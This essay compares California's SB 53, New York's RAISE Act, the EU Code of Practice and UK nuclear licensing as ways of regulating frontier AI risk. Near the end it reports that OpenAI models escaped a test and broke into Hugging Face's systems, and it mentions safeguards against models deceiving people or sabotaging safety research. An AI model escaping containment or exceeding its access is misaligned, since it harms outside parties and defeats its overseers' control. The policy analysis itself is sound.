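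New York's wording is somewhat stronger because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A sentence such as "we use third-party evaluators where appropriate" might pass in California, but New York's Attorney General could fairly ask which risks the evaluators examine, at what stage, and with what access to the model. "Handles" also suggests present practice, whereas an approach may be only an intention. The difference matters because a developer must comply with its own framework. Vague promises are hard to break, so California's wording gives a company that wants to limit its legal exposure a reason to write loosely.

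A detailed framework can still be a poor one. A developer could publish all fifty questions of the quiz, the pass mark and the names of the staff who set it without making the quiz a better test for a dangerous capability. The public may not see all the detail either, because both laws let developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years.

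### Due care in the findings

SB 53 mentions a duty of care only in its findings, the introductory statements in which a legislature explains why it is acting. In the last finding, the legislature declares its intent "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care, in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. New York's findings repeat the sentence almost word for word, with "and" in place of "but". California's wording is more candid, since "but" implies that transparency will not be enough.

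In negligence law, "due care" means roughly the care a sensible person would take in the same position. If the legislature had put those words into section 22757.12, the framework would have been subject to a general standard, as an employer's written safety policy in Britain is subject to section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act. But the words appear in a finding, which creates no such duty. Neither penalty clause mentions due care, so the Attorney General cannot recover a penalty under either law simply because a developer was careless.

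A careless developer may still face legal consequences, because both laws leave its obligations under other law untouched, including negligence law. Someone injured with a model's help could try to sue for negligence, and might cite the finding as a sign of what the legislature expected. But negligence claims normally follow an injury, and the injured person has to show that the developer's conduct caused it, whereas a British employer can break section 2 before anyone is hurt. A remedy that usually comes after the injury is a poor substitute for such a duty when the risk is defined by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

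### What earlier drafts required

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of SB 53's framework. The protocol would have needed to set out protections that would amount to reasonable care if the developer carried them out successfully, and to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.

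The framework with the quiz would have failed SB 1047's "reasonable care" test, because a line in the terms of service could not be called reasonable care against a biological weapon. This standard was the bill's counterpart to "adequate" in nuclear licensing. Earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance" of safety, but Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, accepted the milder wording in August 2024 after criticism from the industry, including from Anthropic.

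New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. This was goal-setting regulation, because it set a required result and left the method to the company. The ban applied no matter how well the company had followed its own protocol. This first version also set stricter requirements for the protocol, which had to describe "reasonable" protections that would, if successful, appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm.

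The New York State Senate bill of January 2026 replaced that entire article with a new one that omits the ban. The definition now refers to protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, but no longer requires that they be reasonable or that they would appropriately reduce risk.

SB 53 never contained a duty of reasonable care, but the version from the summer of 2025 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. Developers' frameworks must still address the use of third parties, but developers may handle that topic as they choose. Removing the audits weakened the bill, though less than it might seem. The auditors would have examined whether a developer had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough for anyone to tell. They would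 not have judged whether the thresholds were safe, so a framework with unsafe thresholds could have passed.

### The reasons for dropping them

Newsom's veto message dealt mostly with which models SB 1047 covered. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers should adopt safety protocols.

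In his veto message, Newsom did not object to a duty of reasonable care as such. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such duty and keeps a threshold based on computing power, the feature he had criticised. His message therefore explains why SB 1047 failed better than it explains the design of SB 53.

A more direct argument for the change is that nobody yet knew what reasonable care in building a frontier model involved. A British licensee can look up decades of relevant good practice, whereas an AI developer in 2024 had a handful of company policies, most of them less than a year old, and might have learned what the law required only when the state sued. SB 53's findings fit this reasoning. They refer to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment" and recognising leading safety practices, which suggests that disclosure should come first and any standard later. This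 is a respectable reason to postpone a detailed standard, but it is less persuasive against a general one. Courts regularly apply "reasonable care" to new activities, and a developer would not need decades of practice to recognise a plainly feeble mitigation.

New York's stated reason was consistency. Governor Hochul's approval memorandum recorded the legislature's agreement to amend the original text, and her announcement presented the amended law as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Consistency is a reason for the two states to share a rule, because the same few companies have to comply in both places and two different frameworks would mean more work for them without obviously making anyone safer. It does not explain why the shared rule should be the one without a ban on unreasonable risk. A company that already followed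 California's law could also have obeyed New York's original ban, since the two did not conflict.

### Federal preemption

Federal law could displace both state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. As of 29 November 2026, no federal law had preempted either state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

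President Trump signed the order, number 14365, on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off certain federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules would impliedly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

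The group has a strong legal point, since an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. But a state may back down without losing in court. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The group says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements.

Congress could settle the matter, and its members have proposed very different terms. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside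 auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as the clause's targets.

Like the state laws, the same bill would require large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. Unlike those laws, it would also require every framework to meet federal minimum requirements, and a new under secretary of commerce would have to start making rules on them within 180 days. Large developers would also undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The bill began as a threat to the state laws, but it could set stricter requirements for frameworks than they do, depending on how the under secretary wrote the minimum requirements.

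Senate negotiators discussed a broader bargain in September. Their draft would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That would have revived, at the federal level, much of what California gave up with SB 1047. But the senators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

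The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are rewriting the bill, and the House will have a Democratic majority from January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. Broadband Breakfast reports that a summary Trahan released on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would displace state laws that protect the public less than it does but leave more protective ones in place. If the rewritten bill keeps its audits and minimum requirements, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could fall below the floor on both points, because neither requires an audit or sets a minimum standard for how safe a framework must be.

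## The framework commitment in the EU Code of Practice

California and New York require developers by statute to have a framework. The EU's AI Act instead requires *providers*, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market, to manage the risks. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the two US laws.

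The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it. But the article does not specify how far the provider must reduce these risks, such as how much protection against biological misuse is enough, and the word "adequate" applies only to cybersecurity. The Act leaves such detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56, these codes should cover measures and procedures for managing systemic risks, in proportion to how severe and probable the risks are.

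### What signing gives a provider

A provider may use a code of practice to demonstrate that it complies with *Article 55* until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard would give the provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities would presume it meets the duties the standard covers. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, described codes as having "limited legal effect" and granting no such presumption. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. The change took effect three days after publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has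 been published* (2026).

The benefits of signing are therefore mostly practical. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Its *General FAQ* adds that they gain trust by being open about the measures they take.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". This is the closest the EU rules come to the wording of a nuclear licence, but it applies to companies that do not use the Code. A signatory can instead point to the Code, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have already found adequate. But they assessed the Code itself, and a company could still follow it while setting lenient limits in its own framework.

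The Code also influences what the Commission expects of companies that have not signed. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses their alternative ways of complying. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, infers from the requests that the Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way.

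Besides xAI, the Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI. The Safety and Security chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, and the list does not show which of the smaller signatories accepted it. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

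Meta publicly refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", in a post quoted by a law firm's article on Mondaq. He complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, because the Code bars providers from proceeding with a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable, and Article 55 contains no explicit rule of that kind. Meta could argue that it can comply with the Act without following such a rule. But a provider that released a model after judging its risks unacceptable would struggle to show that it had mitigated them.

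### One model, from framework to release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter. A signatory that wanted to release a model unusually good at biology, for example, would have to work through most of them before the release date.

The commitment begins with a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. The framework must describe and justify the company's risk acceptance criteria, which are the levels, fixed in advance, at which it will treat a risk as acceptable. For each level of risk, the framework must outline the protections the company would need. It must also estimate when one of the company's models will exceed the highest level any of them has reached so far. The company must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before the model's release. It must then give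 the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval, but the public may get only a summary.

Next, the company identifies the model's systemic risks. These must include the four that the chapter specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The company must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, it develops "appropriate" scenarios. In one, a person with little training might use the model to produce a known pathogen; in another, a skilled biologist might use it to make a pathogen more dangerous. The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

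The company then tests the model. Its evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", and some of the testing must be open-ended, in case the model can do things that nobody thought to look for. The Code also requires scientific rigour, meaning that the results should be accurate in the test setting, a fair guide to what happens outside it, and reproducible. Staff must try to draw out everything the model can do, since a test that misses capabilities makes a model look safer than it is.

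The company uses these results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate in numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or in a word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore study the same risk with equal care and produce estimates that nobody can compare. GovAI reports that the biological evaluations themselves are similarly hard to compare, because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

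Then the company compares the model with its acceptance criteria. For the four specified risks, these must include *risk tiers*, measurable levels defined at least partly by what the model can do. A company might set three tiers for biological weapons:

- **Tier 1:** the model explains published biology about as well as a textbook.
- **Tier 2:** with the model's help, at least half the novices in a trial complete most of the steps toward a dangerous pathogen, while few manage it without the model.
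- **Tier 3:** the model gives experts substantial help in making a pathogen worse than any found in nature.

At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the scale still has a tier for the model if it becomes more dangerous. The company must also include a safety margin, much as a nuclear operating rule allows for thermometer error. The margin must account for tests that may understate the model's abilities, improvements after the tests, and users who get around the protections. Here the company might treat the model as Tier 2 once 30 per cent of novices succeed, instead of waiting for half. The chapter requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

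Suppose 40 per cent succeed. The company's framework treats a Tier 2 model as acceptable only with strong protections, and this model has few. Measure 4.2 allows the company to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and must also add protections and repeat the assessment. California and New York let the developer decide whether its framework contains a rule like this, whereas a signatory to the Code accepts the rule by signing.

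The protections must be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning they should withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The company might filter the model's answers about dangerous pathogens and give the unfiltered version only to biologists it has vetted. It would then test the protected model again, this time with people trying to get past the filter.

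The company must also protect the model against theft, and here the chapter is much more specific. The company names the attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It may prepare for a stronger attacker, but not only for a weaker one. (The whole security commitment falls away if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download.)

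Responsibility for all this must be clear within the company. One arrangement that satisfies the relevant measure includes a board committee that oversees the work and an executive who monitors it and does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this measure as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and provides a checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. Separating the monitoring role from research and product development has a similar purpose to putting an independent member on a nuclear safety committee, since an executive whose main task is to get the model released is badly placed to judge whether it should be.

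Finally, the company writes a Safety and Security Model Report and gives it to the AI Office by the time of release. The report must contain a "detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the company decided to proceed, present the test results and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still provide an interim version with the justification by the time of release.

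The model report resembles a nuclear safety case more than anything in the US laws does. In both, the company must argue that a particular activity is safe enough, show its evidence and identify the assumptions its argument depends on. However, the signatory does not need the Office's agreement before releasing the model.

### Who applies each standard

Several of the chapter's requirements depend on how one interprets an adjective or the noun "adequacy", and the provider is the first to interpret each of these words.

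| Term | What it applies to | How the provider is to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| "State-of-the-art" | The framework, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates | Against "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" |
| "Appropriate" | Scenarios, risk tiers, safety margins and protections | By whether the measure is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk |
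| "Acceptable" | Each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk | By the provider's own criteria, which it must justify |
| "Adequacy" | The framework, which the provider reassesses at least once a year | By whether its processes and measures are appropriate for the risks from its models |
| "Adequate" | Cybersecurity | By the goal it sets for itself, which must cover certain attackers; *Article 55* also makes this standard binding |

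The AI Office can disagree with the provider's judgement, and the term "state-of-the-art" gives it the strongest basis for doing so. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as going beyond best practice, meaning the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at the time. If several companies run laboratory trials with novices and one relies on a fifty-question quiz, the Office can point to the others' trials. In this respect, the Code is more demanding than nuclear regulation, where relevant good practice has to be good enough but need not be the best.

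Comparing companies with one another cannot show that even the best of them is safe. A nuclear regulator recognises a practice as good because it meets the law, whereas best practice under the Code is what providers accept. The state of the art goes beyond best practice, but the same few companies do much of the leading work. If nobody yet has a reliable way to keep a model from helping with a biological attack, a provider can use the most advanced method available and still leave a serious risk.

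The chapter requires a provider to stop if the remaining risk is unacceptable, even if it has the best available protections. But the glossary does not define "acceptable", although it defines "appropriate", "best practice" and "including". It defines acceptance criteria as the criteria in the framework that signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable. These definitions are nearly circular. The criteria must be appropriate, which means suitable for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The framework is meant to ensure that this risk is acceptable, and the provider decides what is acceptable by applying the criteria.

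### A limit the provider sets for itself

The company with the biology model could have excellent tests and strong filters, and honestly estimate a one per cent chance each year that the model will contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people. It could then judge this risk acceptable given the model's value to medicine, and explain why in its framework.

The AI Office could object to this. The company's risk tiers have to be "appropriate", and it has to justify how using them ensures that the risks are acceptable. The chapter's recitals also call for the commitments to be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and they endorse the precautionary principle where scientific evidence is incomplete. A weak justification could therefore fail, but the Office could not cite a maximum probability, because the chapter does not contain one. ONR's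 inspectors, by contrast, have numerical targets for risk and a legal test that courts have applied for decades.

The AI Office could read "acceptable" as a standard that a company can fail to meet, while the company could read it as a decision the Code leaves to the company. The chapter's wording gives some support to both readings, and the AI Act does little to settle the dispute. Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. Christoph Winter, general editor of the Cambridge commentary, observes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions on general-purpose AI models have more than one reasonable interpretation.

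In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that the Office is enforcing against definitions over which it has little power, because providers still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She adds that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. Her first point is largely right, but the second goes too far for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria in the framework and keep a record of their key decisions for the Office to see on request. The Office can therefore find out a good deal about which criteria a signatory has chosen and why, but it has much less basis for judging whether those criteria are right.

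The drafters could set the attacker with €1 million as a minimum because an attacker's staff, time and budget are fairly easy to specify. The probability that a new model will help someone kill thousands of people is far harder to estimate, and a single figure in the Code might have given a false impression of precision. This is a fair reason for not fixing a number in 2025, but a weaker one for leaving "acceptable" without even a general test, such as the British test of reasonable practicability. *Global AI Governance Overview* raises the related objection that the Code requires measurable risk tiers but gives companies too little guidance on how to turn them into a risk management system that works.

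Requiring a company to choose and justify its criteria in advance still has some value. A company that wrote in January that a Tier 2 model needs strong filters will find it awkward to argue in April, when a competitor is about to release a similar model, that weak filters are enough. The requirement constrains a company less when it writes its first framework, because it can finish the framework as late as two weeks before release, when it may already know most of the test results. It can also revise the framework later if it records how and why.

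### How close this comes to the nuclear duty

The framework with the fifty-question quiz could cover every topic on California's list, but it would have several problems under the Code. A quiz is not a state-of-the-art evaluation, and a line in the terms of service will not stop someone who intends to break it. A threshold that requires flawless guidance also leaves no safety margin, and the company would have to explain to the AI Office how it ensures that the risk is acceptable.

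The Code therefore comes much closer than either US law to requiring "adequate arrangements". It sets standards for the quality of the company's tests and protections. The company must also justify its limits, as a nuclear licensee must justify its operating rules in a safety case. A company that follows the chapter must stop when it finds a risk unacceptable, whatever the commercial cost.

But a nuclear licensee must meet these standards as conditions of its licence, whereas an AI provider can decline to sign the Code and try to satisfy *Article 55* another way. The Commission also enforces the Act's general duty to mitigate rather than the chapter's more exact wording.

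The two systems also differ in what a company must do once a risk is within its limits. Suppose another filter would cost €2 million and halve the remaining chance that the biology model contributes to an attack. A nuclear licensee that could halve a comparable risk at that price would have to do so, even if its plant already met every numerical target, unless the cost were grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A signatory has no such express duty once its model meets the signatory's own acceptance criteria. The Office could argue that "appropriate" protections include the filter, but the company could reply that the chapter requires protections that make the risk acceptable, and that the risk is already acceptable under the company's own published criteria.

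## What counts as a breach and what goal that implies

One way to find the goal of a safety law is to ask what a company would have to do to break it. If a company can comply fully and still run an intolerable risk, the law does not require it to control that risk, even if the preamble mentions safety.

Section 22757.15 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a large frontier developer liable to a penalty if it fails to publish or submit a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The New York State Senate bill has the same four grounds, and neither list includes releasing a dangerous model.

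### Four developers with the same model

Four imaginary companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, have trained equally capable models. Forty per cent of novices could complete most of the steps toward a dangerous pathogen with help from any one of these models, and few could without that help.

Alder and Birch have the same demanding framework, which requires a trial with novices before release. If 30 per cent succeed, the company must build a filter and give outside specialists four weeks to try to defeat it. The company may then release the model only if the specialists fail. Cedar and Dogwood share a weak framework, which requires a fifty-question quiz and, if the model passes, a line in the terms of service forbidding misuse.

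Alder does everything it promised. Birch runs the trial and builds the filter, but a competitor is about to release a similar model, so Birch gives the specialists one week instead of four. They have not defeated the filter by then, and Birch releases the model. Cedar's model passes the quiz, and Cedar adds the line to its terms. Dogwood forgets about the quiz and releases its model without the line.

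| | Framework | California and New York | EU | A duty like the nuclear one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Demanding, followed | No breach | Probably no breach | No breach, if the framework is adequate |
| Birch | Demanding, departed from | Breach | Breaks the Code if it signed; may or may not break the Act | Breach: arrangements not implemented |
| Cedar | Weak, followed | Apparently no breach | Breach: tests not state of the art | Breach: arrangements not adequate |
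| Dogwood | Weak, departed from | Breach | Breach | Breach: neither adequate nor implemented |

Under the two American laws, Birch is liable because it violated its own framework. Cedar appears not to be liable, although its model has no filter and is much more dangerous than Birch's. The Attorney General could argue that Cedar's framework is not a "compliant document", but that argument is weak.

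Dogwood is liable too, but only for omitting the quiz and the line in its terms. It can add both in an afternoon. Like Cedar, it will then comply with the law, but its model will be as dangerous as before.

Birch might have avoided liability by changing its framework first. Both laws let a developer make a material change if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Birch could have cut the framework's outside testing period to one week, released the model, and then published the change, explaining that four weeks was too slow. It would have had to avoid misleading anyone in the meantime, but neither law requires a good justification. A nuclear licensee must justify relaxing one of its own limits on safety grounds.

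### The same companies in Europe and under a nuclear duty

Cedar breaches Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, because its quiz does not meet that standard. The duty is binding whether or not Cedar has signed the Code of Practice.

Birch's position is less clear. Signatories commit to implementing their frameworks, so if Birch signed, it has broken that commitment. But the Commission enforces the Act, so it would still have to show that a filter with one week of outside testing did not meet the duty to mitigate systemic risk. If Birch never signed, its broken promise is only evidence that it failed that duty. The EU rules can therefore be more lenient than California's toward a company that departs from a good plan.

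Now suppose the four companies had a duty to make and implement adequate arrangements for preventing misuse of their models. Birch would breach it by not implementing its arrangements, and Cedar by having inadequate ones. In practice, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checks implementation and adequacy separately. At a Sellafield plant, it inspected how staff were implementing the company's arrangements for incidents, staff qualifications and supervision, and left the adequacy of the site-wide arrangements to other inspections (ONR, 2020).

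Alder could also be challenged. Even a demanding framework can leave out a reasonably practicable protection, and following the framework would then be no defence.

A nuclear regulator would probably also treat Cedar more severely than Birch. Under the *ONR Enforcement Management Model* (Foy, 2018), inspectors choose a response by rating how serious the harm could be and how far the company's protections fall short of relevant good practice. Where the potential harm is serious, they rate the risk as substantial if protections are "weakened" and extreme if they are absent or inadequate. If the duty is to have adequate arrangements, a substantial risk normally leads to an enforcement letter. An extreme risk leads to a formal notice or the use of powers under the licence, and inspectors also consider prosecution.

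On that scale, Birch, with a working filter but too little testing, would probably receive a letter. Cedar would receive a notice and might end up in court. Inspectors can raise these starting points if a company has a poor record. The order is reversed under the American laws, where Birch may have to pay up to $1 million and Cedar apparently nothing.

The model also shows that precise rules let inspectors be firmer, because nobody can argue about what the law required. At the same substantial level of risk, a licensee that has broken an explicit legal minimum can expect a notice instead of a letter.

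### Whether other rules catch Cedar

A defender of the American laws could reply that Cedar would not get away with it for long, because it must tell the truth, publish its framework and answer for any harm under ordinary law.

The duty to tell the truth is the most promising of these. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. If Cedar wrote that its safeguards stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, it would be liable. Sincere belief in its quiz would not be a defense, because the statement would also have to be reasonable. Cedar also could not stay silent, because a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model.

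But Cedar could truthfully write that the model answered 43 of 50 questions correctly and that the terms of service prohibit misuse. The Attorney General would have to argue that these statements mislead readers by leaving out what a better test would have found, which is difficult if Cedar never ran one. The rule works best against a company that knows its model is dangerous and hides it, but it gives companies no reason to test for dangers they would rather not know about.

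Publicity might shame Cedar into doing better. Journalists, employees and rival companies can compare its framework with Alder's, and legislators can use what they learn to write a stricter law. That pressure is real, but it is weaker on a company that doesn't sell itself as responsible, because Cedar's customers are mostly not the people a pathogen would kill, and they may prefer a cheaper model with fewer refusals. Publicity also puts more pressure on Birch than on Cedar, because outsiders can more easily show that a company broke a specific promise than that it promised too little.

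Ordinary negligence law is the last resort, and it usually helps only after someone has been hurt. New York's Act expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible, and Cedar would surely blame whoever released the pathogen. Birch might again be worse off in one respect, because a claimant could cite Birch's own framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Public officials have broader tools than an injured person. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter from 15 state attorneys general telling OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The previous month, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' hacking abilities in this way until it could show that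 it could do so responsibly. None of the 15 states was California or New York, so they did not need a law on frontier frameworks to threaten action. The Florida Attorney General's Office has separately sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under a law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and for public nuisance, which broadly means interfering with the public's safety or comfort.

These actions make the reply stronger than negligence alone would. A state can sue over a public nuisance without waiting for 50 deaths, and can ask a court to order a company to stop. But the letter came after a break-in. Cedar's model might be on sale for a year before anything prompted an official to look at it.

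### Which laws set a safety goal

If every licensee of a British nuclear site complied perfectly, each would have adequate arrangements and follow them, and its safety cases would show that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Accidents could still happen, but no licensee would be running a risk that it could reasonably have reduced.

If every large developer fully complied with the California and New York laws, each would have published a framework on ten topics, followed it, told the truth about it and reported its critical incidents. The public would know far more about the risks than before, but the risks could still be of any size.

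The two state laws are therefore management-based regulation with a duty to publish, not goal-setting regulation for safety. They require companies to be honest and consistent, which is a legitimate aim. Companies could once drop their promises quietly, but breaking them now has legal consequences, which makes the promises more believable. However, this only constrains companies whose promises are demanding enough that they might want to break them.

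The nuclear regime is both management-based and goal-setting. The EU regime also has a goal, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and the Code forbids signatories from proceeding when a risk is unacceptable. But the goal is incomplete because neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on how much risk may remain.

### Penalties and who can seek them

Penalties in California depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. An employee can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but not over a weak or broken framework. In New York the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General may sue, but the Act gives private individuals no right to. A large developer that operates in New York without filing a required statement about its ownership and contacts also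 faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

These are small sums for the companies concerned. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01 per cent. If three more weeks of testing would have cost Birch more than that in lost sales, it would have made money by breaking its promise, before counting the damage to its reputation. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which neither law defines. Birch released one model and broke one promise, but the Attorney General might try to count each day the model stayed on sale as a separate violation.

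The EU's penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $300 million. The Commission can impose the fine without suing first.

For a nuclear licensee, breaking a licence condition is a crime. ONR can prosecute in England and Wales, while in Scotland it reports the case to the public prosecutor, who decides whether to prosecute. According to Foy, ONR normally expects to prosecute if, for example, a breach caused a death, a company recklessly disregarded safety, or its management fell far below the legal standard and created significant risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, a court can also convict a director or manager whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's offence. The framework penalties in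 the two state laws apply only to the developer.

### The THORP prosecution

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 its operator, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, discovered that about 83,000 litres of this highly radioactive liquid had leaked from a broken pipe into a shielded cell. The leak had gone unnoticed for around eight months. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, investigators blamed faulty leak detection equipment and staff who had not followed key operating instructions.

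The Health and Safety Executive, whose inspectors regulated nuclear sites before ONR existed, prosecuted the company for breaching three licence conditions. The charges, as summarised in Nuclear Monitor (2006), were failing to make and comply with written instructions, failing to keep safety systems in good working order, and failing to ensure that radioactive material was contained and that any leaks were detected and reported. These descriptions correspond to Conditions 24, 27 and 34 of the standard licence.

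The company pleaded guilty, and the judge reduced its fine from £750,000 to £500,000 because of the plea. It also paid £68,000 in costs. The judge criticised a culture in which workers tolerated alarms. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* notes that the leak had not put workers or the public at risk, so the regulator obtained a conviction without having to show that anyone had been harmed.

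THORP resembles Birch more than Cedar. The company had instructions but did not follow them, and none of the charges rested on the general duty to make and implement adequate arrangements. The case shows that breaking a licence condition is a crime, but is weak evidence that a British court would convict a company for faithfully following a poor plan.

Regulators usually respond to poor plans by requiring improvements rather than going to court. After ONR made findings about Sellafield's arrangements under Condition 14, the company had to produce an improvement plan, revise its process for writing safety cases, and then demonstrate that it was using the new process properly (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2023). Cedar, too, would more likely have to rewrite its framework than face a jury.

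The THORP fine was less than the maximum for one violation in California. The shutdown cost more than the fine. THORP was still closed at the end of 2006, and Nuclear Monitor reports estimates of the accident's total cost ranging from £50 million to hundreds of millions.

### The first cases against AI developers

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The group argued that this rating triggered a promise of extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

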